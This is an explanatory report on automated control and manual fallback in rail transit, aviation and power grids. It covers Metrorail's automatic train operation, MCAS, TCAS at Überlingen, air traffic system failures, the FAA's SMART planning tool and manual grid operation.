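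The most serious drawback of manual driving was the danger of drivers passing red signals. Metrorail has no mechanical device beside the track to stop a train at a red signal, so it relies on a speed command of 0. In some manual settings, a driver can still move the train at just under 15 mph despite that command, because trains sometimes have to move when commands fail. A driver who makes a mistake can therefore pass a red signal without triggering the brakes.

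The Federal Transit Administration counted 68 such overruns between January 2012 and July 2016. None caused a collision between trains, but in four cases trains came within 500 feet of each other. In three cases between October 2015 and July 2016, a train or maintenance vehicle came within seconds of hitting a passenger train or workers on the track. Eight overruns damaged switches. The investigators mostly blamed drivers and controllers for breaking the rules, but also cited unfamiliar track, inattention when leaving stations and poor radio communication.

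WMSC's *Red Signal Overruns* (2024) describes one of the worst later cases. In November 2023, a driver who had qualified three months earlier was working a stretch of the Silver Line for the first time. A controller gave the train permission to go as far as a red signal near Spring Hill station, but the driver thought the permission extended to the next station. The driver had earlier switched on a mode that lets a train move despite a speed command of 0, and it stayed on after the station stop. The train passed the signal and stopped a few hundred feet from an oncoming passenger train.

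Automatic driving would probably not have prevented that near miss. Track work had forced trains in both directions onto one track, and Metrorail still requires manual driving in that situation. The overrun counts also include overruns in rail yards and by maintenance vehicles, which the withdrawal did not affect, so they overstate the harm it did. The size of the overstatement is hard to judge because the federal count starts in 2012 and has no figure for the years of automatic driving before the crash.

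### The return and red signals

Automatic driving returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024, to the Green and Yellow Lines on 23 May 2025 and to the Blue, Orange and Silver Lines on 15 June. For three weeks, automatic Yellow trains and manual Blue trains shared tracks, as inspectors recorded in WMSC's *ATO Inspection Red, Blue, Green and Yellow Line* (2025). They could do so because the protection layer works in both modes.

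By early June, no automatic train on the Red Line had passed a red signal, while Sundaram counted three such overruns on the lines still in manual mode. WMATA repeated the claim that automatic trains had a clean record in *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation* (2025). Automatic operation probably reduces overruns, because an automatic train does not start against a command of 0, but the counts are too small to prove it. If the Red Line ran a third of the service, one or two overruns would be expected there at the manual lines' rate, and there would be none by chance about one time in five.

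Totals for the whole system have not clearly fallen:

| Period | Red-signal overruns | Average per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 17 | 1.4 | Federal Transit Administration |
| 2013 | 11 | 0.9 | Federal Transit Administration |
| 2014 | 14 | 1.2 | Federal Transit Administration |
| 2015 | 16 | 1.3 | Federal Transit Administration |
| January to July 2016 | 10 | 1.4 | Federal Transit Administration |
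| 2023 | 9 | 0.8 | WMSC |
| 1 January to 19 July 2024 | 11 | 1.7 | WMSC |
| 2025 | 12 | 1.0 | WMSC |
| First 98 days of 2026 | 6 | 1.8 | WMSC |

These totals combine automatic and manual trains, so it is unclear from them whether automatic driving failed to prevent overruns or whether the remaining ones happened where people still drive. The commission calls the rise in 2026 statistically significant, which seems too strong, because even at the 2025 rate, six or more overruns in 98 days would occur by chance about one time in nine.

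### Why the commission held up the expansion

Automatic trains had trouble with a different task, stopping at the platform. In a station overrun, a train stops with part of its length beyond the platform. According to WMSC's annual report (2026), the train may hit track workers or equipment, passengers may be unable to get out in an emergency, and police may be unable to get in.

In April 2025, the commission refused to let WMATA extend automatic driving beyond the Red Line. It had counted 217 station overruns there since December, nearly two a day, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system* (2025). About 38 percent were by three or more cars, or at least 225 feet. The commission's engineering director, Paul Smith, argued that the system could not be relied on to stop trains at fixed points, as it was meant to. WMATA replied that only three stops in 10,000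 went wrong and that human drivers, unlike the automatic trains, had run red signals.

Both sides' figures are consistent, because the Red Line makes so many stops. Sundaram gives 1,158,288 automatic stops up to 3 June, with 99.98 percent at the right marker, and the remaining 0.02 percent is more than 200 stops. The two sides disagreed about which errors matter more. A red-signal overrun can put two trains on a collision course, while in a station overrun the protection layer normally still keeps trains apart. WMATA had a good argument that it was exchanging a few very dangerous errors for many less dangerous ones. But the commission could reasonably ask it to reduce station overruns before extending automatic driving to five more lines.

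Drivers caused some of the errors by pressing a "station stop cancel" button that overrode the automatic stop, and by early May WMATA had disabled it on the older cars. It also updated software on its newest cars, the 7000 series, and checked that drivers followed the rules. The commission approved automatic driving on the Green and Yellow Lines on 20 May. WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* reported 25 station overruns in their first ten days, compared with 40 in the Red Line's first ten.

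The improvement did not last once the remaining lines switched to automatic driving. WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) reports 538 station overruns on Metrorail from 1 January to 29 October 2025, against 111 in the same months of 2024, when people drove most trains. It also describes a night-time test of new software in November 2025. At one station, the test train stopped with a distance error and then had to creep in at about 5 mph. On its way back, it stopped short of the correct marker at the same station.

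The long withdrawal of automatic driving had made station overruns harder to fix. The 7000-series cars entered service during the manual years and had run little under automatic control before its return, according to WMSC's *Minutes* (2026). Engineers had to learn how the cars behaved while the trains were carrying passengers. WMATA reviewed individual overruns and traced them to a mixture of brakes, software, track conditions and the way staff ran the trains. In March 2026, the commission still called station overruns a "significant safety concern".

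### Automation or higher speeds

WMATA raised its speed limits as it brought back automatic driving, so the eight minutes saved on the Red Line cannot all be credited to automation. The commission approved the two changes together. Vantuono reports in *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* a new maximum of 75 mph, with limits on parts of the outer Blue, Orange and Silver Lines rising from 55 mph to 65 or 75. With or without automatic driving, a train travelling five miles at a steady 75 mph takes almost a minute and a half less than at 55.

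Automatic driving and higher speed limits don't have to go together. In 2009, the Red Line's automatic trains were limited to 59 mph on track that could support 75 mph. WMATA could also have raised the limits for human drivers, with the protection layer enforcing them. Vantuono links the shorter Red Line timetable to several months of experience with automatic running, which suggests that some of the gain came from more consistent driving. But the published times do not include automatic trains at the old speeds or manual trains at the new ones, so eight minutes is better read as an upper limit on the delay that manual driving caused.

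The comparison of station overruns also mixes automation with higher speeds. Between 23 and 31 May 2025, the automatic Green and Yellow Lines had 28 station overruns, while manual trains across the system had 7. A train that brakes at the same rate needs 40 percent more distance to stop from 65 mph than from 55, so higher speeds leave less room for error at stations. WMSC's *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment* (2025) records that technicians changed the maximum approach speed at Arlington Cemetery station so that trains would need less distance to stop, which confirms that speed played a part in the overruns.

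### Where people still drive

Metrorail's plan for returning to automatic driving kept manual driving for bad weather, single-track running, rail yards, trips without passengers and places where crews are on the track. Drivers therefore still need their manual skills, sometimes at short notice, although they now practise them less. On 25 August 2025, a failed track circuit put trains onto a single track near Shaw-Howard U station for at least an hour, according to WMSC's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025).

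Manual driving is still riskiest without the protection layer. On the night of 18 February 2026, four trains in a row lost their speed commands at Capitol South station. Controllers let the drivers cut out the protection and gave each train a clear section of track. They also followed the rules on emptying the train and keeping to 15 mph for the first train, but WMSC found that they followed neither rule for the other three. Two days later, a train with its protection cut out passed a red signal near West Falls Church station, and WMSC listed the driver's failure to keep to 15 mph as a contributing factor.

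## Human override and manual fallback in aviation

A Metrorail train stops if it gets no speed command, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, so a pilot who switches off an automatic system has to take over its work at once. Pilots do this on ordinary flights, usually without trouble, which makes the cockpit the most practised case of human override. Air traffic controllers instead fall back on handling fewer flights. Nearly all the experience in both places comes from conventional software that follows written rules. The exception is SMART, an AI planning tool introduced in September 2026 by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control.

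### How much MCAS could do

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose is already high, the engines add lift ahead of the wing, and the pilot needs too little force to pull the nose higher. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to restore the usual feel of the controls. MCAS is an automated controller that does not use machine learning. It responds to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle is too high, MCAS turns the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

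The original version of MCAS took its reading from a single sensor. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with a thumb switch, but five seconds after they let go, MCAS would activate again if the reading was still high. The software therefore limited each activation but not the total movement. The waterworks would have the same problem if its AI model could cut the chlorine feed by up to 10 percent of its current setting at a time. Seven full cuts would bring the feed below half its original level.

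On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea near Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, false readings set it off again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, an international panel found that MCAS was overly aggressive and that nobody had evaluated it as a complete function during certification.

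The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. FAA (2020) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the strength of the trim as separate safety issues, and Boeing changed all three:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Two, which must agree, or MCAS switches off |
| Repetition | Could start again after each correction | One nose-down command each time the angle of attack rises too far |
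| Strength | A limit on each push, none on the total | A limit on the total, which pilots can counter with the control column |

The sensor check deals with the fault that started both accidents. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that the comparison happens after the flight control computers process the readings, so it also catches processing errors. But the check works only if the two readings differ. If both sensors were wrong in the same way, MCAS could still act on a false value, and the limits on how often and how strongly it can act would then have to protect the aircraft. Those limits work without anyone having to identify the fault.

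Leeham News argues that very little had to change to make a false MCAS activation harmless. That supports limiting a system's authority as a form of removal, provided that the limit covers everything the system can do over a flight. Leeham News also says pilots can fly the MAX without MCAS, so the system can turn off when its sensors disagree. Many automated systems lack this advantage. If a waterworks turned off its automated dosing, for example, something else would have to set the chlorine dose.

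The redesign also gave every MAX a warning for pilots when the two sensors disagree, which had been optional on some aircraft, AVweb reported. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made the new software and crew procedures compulsory. Every grounded MAX also needed rerouted wiring, a sensor test and a check flight before it could carry passengers again, according to Aviation Today (2020).

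### Taking over by hand

A button on the control column disconnects the autopilot, and another on the thrust levers disconnects the automatic throttle. The pilot then controls the aircraft with the column, pedals and levers. Disconnecting them takes about a second, and crews do it before most landings.

The autopilot disconnect button could not stop MCAS, which worked only while the autopilot was off. A crew had to recognise that the stabiliser was moving by itself, flip two cut-out switches on the centre console, and turn a wheel by hand to bring the nose level. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, the day before the crash. An extra pilot travelling in the cockpit helped the crew diagnose it, and they used the switches and flew on to Jakarta with manual trim.

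The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, which disconnected MCAS and left them to trim the aircraft by hand with a wheel. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel almost impossible to turn. The electric trim came back on, apparently because the pilots needed it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Pilots also had little help in recognising the fault. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that Boeing had rejected a light to show that MCAS was active. Boeing assumed in its safety case that a pilot would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. Even with a working switch, the override was a weak defence because a pilot who took ten seconds to respond could be too late.

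Manual fallback also depends on pilots who can still fly well by hand, which the crew of Air France 447 failed to do in 2009 after their autopilot disconnected.

### Flights that need an autopilot

Even when pilots take over without difficulty, they may lose permission to continue as planned, because some flight rules require automation. For example, regulators reduced the vertical gap between aircraft flying at 29,000 to 41,000 feet from 2,000 feet to 1,000 feet, which increased the number of usable levels from seven to thirteen. To fly with the smaller gap, an aircraft needs two independent height-measuring systems and an automatic system that holds the chosen level.

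If the automatic height-keeping fails, the crew must tell the controller, who then restores the 2,000-foot gap around that aircraft or, more usually, sends it out of the closely spaced levels. The pilots can hold a height by hand, though less steadily and with more effort over several hours. A jet sent below 29,000 feet burns more fuel, so a long flight may have to land early. A failure on one aircraft is a minor disruption, but if every aircraft lost its automatic height-keeping, the closely spaced levels would be reduced from thirteen to seven, cutting capacity there by nearly half.

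Fog limits manual landings more than automatic ones. On a standard instrument approach, the pilot must see the runway or its lights by 200 feet above the ground, and needs visibility of about 550 metres along the runway. At 140 knots on a normal descent, an aircraft at 200 feet is about 16 seconds from touchdown. With automatic landing, suitable aircraft can land at suitable airports with only 75 metres of visibility, a distance they cover in about one second, which is too little time for any pilot to find the runway by eye and line up with it.

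If the automatic landing system fails in such fog, the crew climbs away and flies to another airport, using fuel carried for this purpose. Pilots whose aircraft have displays that project guidance onto their view ahead may land by hand in thicker fog than the standard rule permits. Removing automatic landing would therefore prevent many aircraft from landing at some foggy airports, though some aircraft could still land by hand.

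In both cases the fallback is safe because regulators decided in advance what an aircraft without automation must give up. The fallback reduces capacity, and this loss is the term K in the inequality for removal. The loss is larger than a comparison with the days before automation suggests, because airlines have filled the extra flight levels with traffic.

### Überlingen and the duty to follow the machine

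On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that follows fixed rules and works independently of controllers on the ground. TCAS exchanges signals with nearby aircraft, estimates how soon they will meet, and warns the pilots. If the danger remains, the two units coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

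Forty-three seconds before the collision, a controller in Zurich who had noticed the conflict late told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued an instruction to climb to the Tupolev and an instruction to descend to the Boeing. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew kept descending after the controller repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

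Either TCAS's plan or the controller's would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. TCAS told the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. Under the controller's plan, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev, which had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they collided, would have passed beneath it. Instead, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller did not know that TCAS had told the Boeing to descend, and the Tupolev's crew did not know that the Boeing was descending.

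The controller that night was working two positions alone while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment and tried to call him, but could not get through. A person who can overrule a machine may therefore have worse information than the machine, especially if the person's own tools have failed.

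The problem had appeared before the accident, in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. International guidance at the time was not clear enough about which instruction took priority, and the Tupolev operator's manuals gave great weight to the controller's instructions.

The International Civil Aviation Organization tightened its procedures in 2003. A crew that receives a TCAS command must now follow it at once, even if a controller has ordered the opposite. The pilots report the command, and the controller gives that aircraft no further manoeuvring instructions until the pilots say the conflict is over. Pilots may depart from the command if following it would endanger the aircraft, for instance if they are also warned that they are about to stall or hit the ground.

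This rule is the strongest counter-example to the idea that a person should always make the final decision. It suits TCAS because the task is narrow, the measurements are simple, there are only seconds to act, and the two aircraft have to coordinate their choices. An unnecessary command also usually changes an aircraft's height by only a few hundred feet. Many AI systems do not share these conditions. A model that recommended a medical treatment or a power switching action would meet few of them, so Überlingen is a poor argument for giving it the same priority.

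### Flying with fewer pilots

Large airliners need at least two pilots. On long flights, airlines carry a third or fourth so that pilots can take turns resting while two remain at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement known as extended minimum-crew operations. A more radical proposal is to have only one pilot on board.

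Both would weaken the human fallback. The second pilot checks the first pilot's actions, shares the work when automation fails, and takes over if the first pilot collapses. A pilot who has just woken up may need several minutes to think clearly and understand the situation, but the crew of a 737 MAX with a false MCAS activation had seconds to respond.

In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published research it had commissioned on reduced crews. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could show that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. Their concerns included fatigue, drowsiness after waking, undetected incapacity and the loss of cross-checking. EASA set aside its plans for early rules on reduced crews and turned to cockpit technology that might first make two-pilot flights safer.

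EASA has not permanently ruled out smaller crews, but it has put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot. This makes sense because two-pilot flying already has an excellent safety record to compare with. In the debate about AI in vital services, the burden often falls instead on those who want to remove the AI.

### Typing in flight plans by hand

The fallback for air traffic control is to cut the number of flights to what controllers can manage with the equipment they have left. They can't stop aircraft in midair, but they can keep others safely at the gate, and each landing reduces the remaining work.

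The UK had to fall back on manual processing of flight plans on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday. NATS, the company that controls aircraft en route over the UK, receives flight plans through software that converts them into a form its controllers can use. One plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, contained two waypoints with the code DVL, Devils Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software confused them, could not work out a valid route across the UK, and shut itself down to avoid sending controllers bad data.

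The backup took over and received the same plan. It ran the same software, so it shut down too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds. This was a common-cause failure in ordinary software. A second copy of a program protects against a broken computer, but it fails on the same inputs as the first.

NATS had about four hours of flight data already stored, which served as a buffer. After that, staff had to enter flight plans by hand. The software could process several hundred plans an hour, while staff could enter about 60, according to the independent review that the UK Civil Aviation Authority commissioned. At that rate, staff working around the clock could enter 1,440 plans a day, a small share of a busy summer day's traffic. NATS therefore restricted the number of flights to keep the remaining ones safe.

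The review also found that people had made the delay longer. The engineer on call was at home and could not restart the system remotely, so he spent about an hour and a half travelling to work. Staff did not contact the software's manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure. NATS restored automatic processing in the afternoon, but airlines needed days to move aircraft, crews and passengers back into position.

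More than 700,000 passengers suffered cancellations or delays. The review estimated the total cost to airlines, passengers and others at between £75 million and £100 million. It did not find that the fallback had endangered anyone in the air. The manual method protected safety but almost completely failed to maintain service. Repairing the system sooner would have saved more flights than speeding up manual data entry.

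### The American ground stop of November 2026

When the UK lost a planning system, controllers could still see and talk to aircraft. On 13 November 2026, the FAA had trouble with the network that carries controllers' radio and radar signals, which manual data entry cannot replace. At about 3.30 pm Eastern Time, the FAA stopped departures across the United States. The stop lasted until 8.15 pm and was the longest since the attacks of September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (2026).

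The trouble began at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was replacing copper lines with optical fibre. FAA head Bryan Bedford testified that a technician had tried and failed to install a new router on 21 October, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The technician came back on 13 November and again had difficulty, because the main fibre line had a fault he did not know about. He forced the installation through, and the router sent a flood of messages over the backup copper line and into the wider network.

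Older equipment was soon receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Radio and radar signals became intermittent at 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic and at several facilities that handle aircraft near airports. At times the connection attempts affected both primary and backup lines. According to Business Standard, some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working throughout, and controllers used these to handle the aircraft already in the air.

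About 3,500 aircraft were airborne when the stop began, and all of them landed safely. At least 827 diverted, including 670 that returned to their departure airports. Military, police and life-saving flights continued. This is good evidence that the fallback protects lives, since the failure reached most of the country's control centres. However, the fallback relied on some radios and radars still working, so a total loss of communications would have been a much harder test.

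Airlines cancelled 12,462 flights that day by the FAA's count, but the agency says the stop did not cause all of them. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* gives a lower figure of 9,132 from the tracking company FlightAware. Travel Noire (2026), citing Reuters, puts the number of affected passengers at more than 1.5 million and cancellations over three days at more than 18,000.

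Those involved still disagree about who was at fault. Bedford blames a bad installation, while L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new device, believes it worked as the installer had configured it. The FAA had installed such devices at least 68 times before without trouble, but that was weak evidence that an installation would go well at the site where the main line was already faulty. On 2 December, the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked for an independent investigation of the contractor.

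People suspected AI because the FAA had extended SMART nationwide only three days earlier. Officials and the tool's maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports the FAA's statement that SMART does not feed information directly into air traffic control. The FAA and the maker both have an interest in denying a connection, but the contractor, which would benefit from another explanation, also attributes the failure to routers.

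The November failure was one of several in which a backup did not help:

| Failure | What went wrong first | Why the backup did not help |
|---|---|---|
| US, January 2023 | A damaged file stopped the system that sends safety notices to pilots | It read the same damaged file |
| UK, August 2023 | Software could not process a flight plan | It ran the same software on the same plan |
| US, 21 September 2026 | A circuit failed in Philadelphia | A construction crew had cut the line |
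| US, 13 November 2026 | A new router flooded the network | The flood travelled over it |

In the September case, two separate faults happened to coincide. In the other three, the original problem reached the backup. The January 2023 failure stopped departures for about 90 minutes, according to Fortune's *FAA says computer failure that grounded thousands of flights was caused by 2 contractors*. In all four cases, controllers kept people safe as a last resort by handling fewer aircraft. This works for air traffic because most passengers can wait on the ground, but a hospital or water utility that cut its service as much might do serious harm.

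### SMART and what stands behind it

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight schedules, traffic and controller staffing, and predicts where congestion will develop. It then suggests other routes or departure times. The FAA has usually closed large rectangular blocks of airspace around storms. NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* reports that SMART is supposed to help planners find the narrow gaps that aircraft could safely use.

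SMART has only advisory authority, and its suggestions pass through several people before they can affect an aircraft. According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington study the output and send recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to local facilities, where managers accept or reject them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and their equipment is separate from SMART.

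A bad suggestion could still do some harm. If SMART wrongly predicted a gap in a storm and nobody noticed, aircraft might arrive to find the route closed. Controllers would then have to turn them around, adding to their work at a bad time. The harm would probably be small if controllers could see the aircraft and the pilots had enough fuel. The people checking SMART therefore don't need to catch every error, unlike the operator who receives false advice about a power switch.

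How well they check is unknown. The controllers' union said it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). The FAA began with airports around Washington on 21 September and expanded to all 22 centres on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. When a member of Congress asked Bedford which benchmarks had justified the expansion, he named none, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. He said the agency was still validating the tool with airlines, and that people in the industry had asked to try it on more routes.

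The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. If it failed now, planners could go back to the tools and methods they used before September 2026, and they would lose little. By the FAA's figures, SMART helped to reroute 180 flights in its first 50 days, fewer than four a day, and saved an average of 10 minutes on each. That is 30 hours of flying time in total, in a country with tens of thousands of flights a day.

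This arrangement may not last. The FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)* sets out a five-year plan to replace the agency's aging traffic-planning system. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes SMART as an enhancement within that replacement, and Air Space Intelligence has the contract for both. Once the old system is gone, SMART and the planning tools behind it will share data and a supplier. A fault in the shared data could then disable both, as the damaged file disabled a main system and its backup in January 2023.

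In November, two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA what would keep air traffic control reliable if SMART failed, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

The answer will matter more if SMART succeeds. The FAA expects it to create capacity for new airlines, cargo operators and new kinds of aircraft. If airlines fill that capacity, planners who lose SMART will face more flights than their predecessors ever scheduled without it, and going back to the old method would mean cancelling flights. Controllers would have a similar problem without automatic height-keeping, because they would have to fit thirteen levels of traffic into seven. The FAA could limit the problem by regularly measuring how much traffic its staff can plan without SMART, and by having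 a tested way to cut the schedule to that level.

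## What power grid operators can and cannot run by hand

How much of a grid people can run by hand depends on how much time each task allows. Grid operators have less time to react than air traffic controllers, who can hold aircraft at the gate if they lose their software. The wires store almost no electricity, so power stations have to match consumption from one second to the next. Operators can cut off customers to restore the balance, but after a large failure they would have to do so faster than anyone can read a screen. Nearly all the automation is conventional, built from relays, fixed formulas and ordinary software. Control rooms use AI models mainly for forecasting and advice.

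### Four time scales

European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles of alternating current a second, and North American grids run at 60. If generation falls short of consumption, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency drops. A surplus speeds them up and raises the frequency. Some of the grid's automation keeps generation and consumption in balance, and some disconnects faulty equipment.

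| Time available | Task | What the automation does | Can people replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protective relays | Disconnect a line or machine that has a fault | No |
| Seconds | Frequency response | Adjusts output as the frequency moves, and cuts off customers if it falls too far | No |
| Seconds to minutes | Automatic generation control | Brings the frequency and the flows to neighbouring grids back to target | Partly, with coarser control |
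| Minutes to hours | Dispatch and switching | Helps to schedule power stations, and opens or closes lines by remote control | Yes, with enough staff, telephones and information |

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line. When a tree falls across the line, the relay signals a circuit breaker (a large switch) to open, and on a high-voltage line the current typically stops within about a tenth of a second. A person needs about twice that long to react to a light. If the current kept flowing while someone decided what to do, it could melt the conductors, and nearby generators could fall out of step with the rest of the grid. Engineers built relays from coils and moving contacts long before they had microprocessors, so a utility can do this step without software, but it still needs an automatic relay.

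Frequency response must work within a few seconds. A governor on a turbine lets in more steam or water when the frequency falls, and batteries do the same job electronically. If that isn't enough, relays cut off customers in blocks, starting at 49 Hz in continental Europe.

Governors stop the frequency from falling further but leave it slightly off target. Automatic generation control then corrects the remaining error, using a central computer that recalculates the shortfall every few seconds and sends new output targets to selected power stations. People can also do this job by hand. Britain's grid operator has long managed without such a system by instructing power stations individually, and the Nordic countries introduced one only in 2013. Both kept their automatic governors, which gave staff minutes to act instead of seconds.

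Manual control is much coarser than automatic control. A computer that sends targets to 50 power stations every four seconds sends 3,750 targets in five minutes. Five dispatchers who need a minute for each telephone call can give 25 instructions in the same time. They would have to change the output of a few large stations in big steps and keep more spare capacity running to cover the resulting mismatch between supply and demand.

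People already make most decisions about dispatch and switching, but they need accurate information about the grid. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working and the operators didn't notice. The backup server took over the same stalled program and also failed. The operators had about an hour to act by hand between the loss of the first major line and the start of an unstoppable cascade, but they didn't know they needed to. Investigators later concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron during that hour could have prevented the blackout, which affected about 50 million people.

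### Why nobody can catch a falling frequency by hand

Spinning generators store energy, and this gives the grid its first few seconds after a failure. Engineers measure the store by the inertia constant H, the number of seconds for which it could supply the generators' full output. Immediately after a loss of generation, the frequency falls each second by

f0 × ΔP / (2H)

where f0 is the normal frequency and ΔP is the lost share of generation.

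Suppose a 50 Hz grid with an H of 4 seconds loses 5 percent of its generation. The energy stored in its spinning machines makes up the shortfall and shrinks by 1.25 percent a second (5 percent divided by 4). Stored energy depends on the square of the speed, so the speed falls only half as fast, which is why the formula contains a 2. The frequency therefore drops by 0.625 percent, or about 0.31 Hz, a second. If nothing responded, it would take about 3.2 seconds to reach 49 Hz, where relays begin to cut off European customers.

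| Lost share of generation | Inertia H | Initial fall per second | Time to fall 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 s | 0.13 Hz | 8.0 s |
| 5% | 6 s | 0.21 Hz | 4.8 s |
| 5% | 4 s | 0.31 Hz | 3.2 s |
| 5% | 2 s | 0.63 Hz | 1.6 s |
| 10% | 2 s | 1.25 Hz | 0.8 s |

These times are slightly too short, because many motors draw less power as the frequency falls. If a 1 percent drop in frequency cuts consumption by 1 percent, a common assumption, the 3.2 seconds become about 4.1. No dispatcher could read the alarm, find spare capacity and bring it into use in that time. Wind turbines and solar panels usually connect through electronics that add no inertia, so H tends to fall as they replace spinning generators. Batteries can make up for this by responding in a fraction of a second, but their response also has to be automatic.

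The formula also applies when demand suddenly drops, which makes the frequency rise. In 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids, issued its most serious level of alert about AI training centres, cryptocurrency miners and other large computing sites. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports events in which more than 1,000 megawatts of this demand dropped off within seconds, and says NERC warned that such losses can happen too fast for operators to respond. On a hypothetical 60 Hz grid with 50,000 megawatts of generation and an H of 4 seconds, losing 1,000 megawatts of demand would raise the frequency by 0.15 Hz a second.

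### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the remote controls of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. They opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, where lines meet and transformers change the voltage, and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They also disabled some of the equipment that carried remote commands, so the companies could not close all the breakers again from their control rooms.

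Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring supply within about six hours. Crews spend much of such a recovery travelling. If five crews visit 30 substations and need 45 minutes for each, they finish in four and a half hours.

Restoring remote control took far longer. More than two months after the attack, the control centres were still not fully working, and staff had to operate some breakers on site. Staffing substations for manual operation is expensive. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for leave and sickness, so 30 substations would need 150. A company that sends crews out from a depot needs fewer people, but its customers wait longer after each fault.

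Older equipment helped because crews could work the breakers on site without the remote-control system. The companies also still had people who knew how, because staff had run the network by hand before remote control was added. A utility that has replaced its local controls with software, or closed its depots, may have neither advantage. Ukraine's experience later helped persuade the US Congress to order research into analogue grid controls.

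This success covers only the slowest of the four time scales. The lines and breakers were intact, and the rest of the national grid kept running on its ordinary relays and governors, so the crews were reconnecting customers to a stable grid and did not have to control its frequency by hand. A second attack in December 2016 cut power to part of Kyiv, and staff again restored it by manual switching, this time in about an hour. Manual switching would have helped much less if either attack had destroyed large transformers, which can take many months to replace.

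### Too much voltage in Spain

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated, led by two people from unaffected grid operators, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. The panel's final report, published in March 2026, describes the blackout as the first in Europe to begin with too much voltage. None of the causes it identifies is a failure of an AI model.

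Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage differs from place to place. Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Voltage rises near equipment that supplies reactive power and falls near equipment that absorbs it. Long lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, so voltage tends to rise on a lightly loaded grid. Operators can lower it by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, and in Spain they did this by hand.

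In the half-hour before the collapse, power on the grid twice began to swing between regions. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. Another standard measure, which Spain's grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) calls highly effective, is to fix the power on a direct-current link to France. The measures also left the lines more lightly loaded and the voltage higher. During the swings, operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower voltage, because the voltage was then too low.

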